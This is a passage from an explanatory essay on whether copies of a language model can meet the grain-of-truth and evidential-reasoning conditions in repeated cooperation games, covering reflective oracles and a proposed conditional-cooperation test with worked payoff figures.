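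Proofs and constructed games support the comparison, not experiments with trained models. A language model has finitely many parameters and learns by gradient descent, without keeping an explicit probability for every universe. Nobody has shown that its predictions contain a grain of truth about other models that are predicting it. Language models also often predict their own behaviour poorly in existing tests.

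The convergence theorem doesn't require an oracle, and in a simple repeated game the grain-of-truth condition can hold for a small set of policies. Universal agents, which consider every computable universe, do need an oracle. Leike and colleagues showed that some reflective oracles are *limit computable*, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. But there is no general way to tell when the guesses have settled, so no real machine could run the ideal agent exactly.

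Developers could still test whether copies of a language model have the kind of link that evidential reasoning requires. They could compare how often one copy cooperates when the other cooperates with how often it does so when the other defects, in situations where neither copy could have known in advance what either would do. This would be a better test than counting how often their moves match. Two copies that each independently cooperate 95% of the time would match in 90.5% of games, well above the threshold of 5/7. But a copy that knew the other's 95% rate could expect 2.85 from cooperating and 4.80 from defecting.
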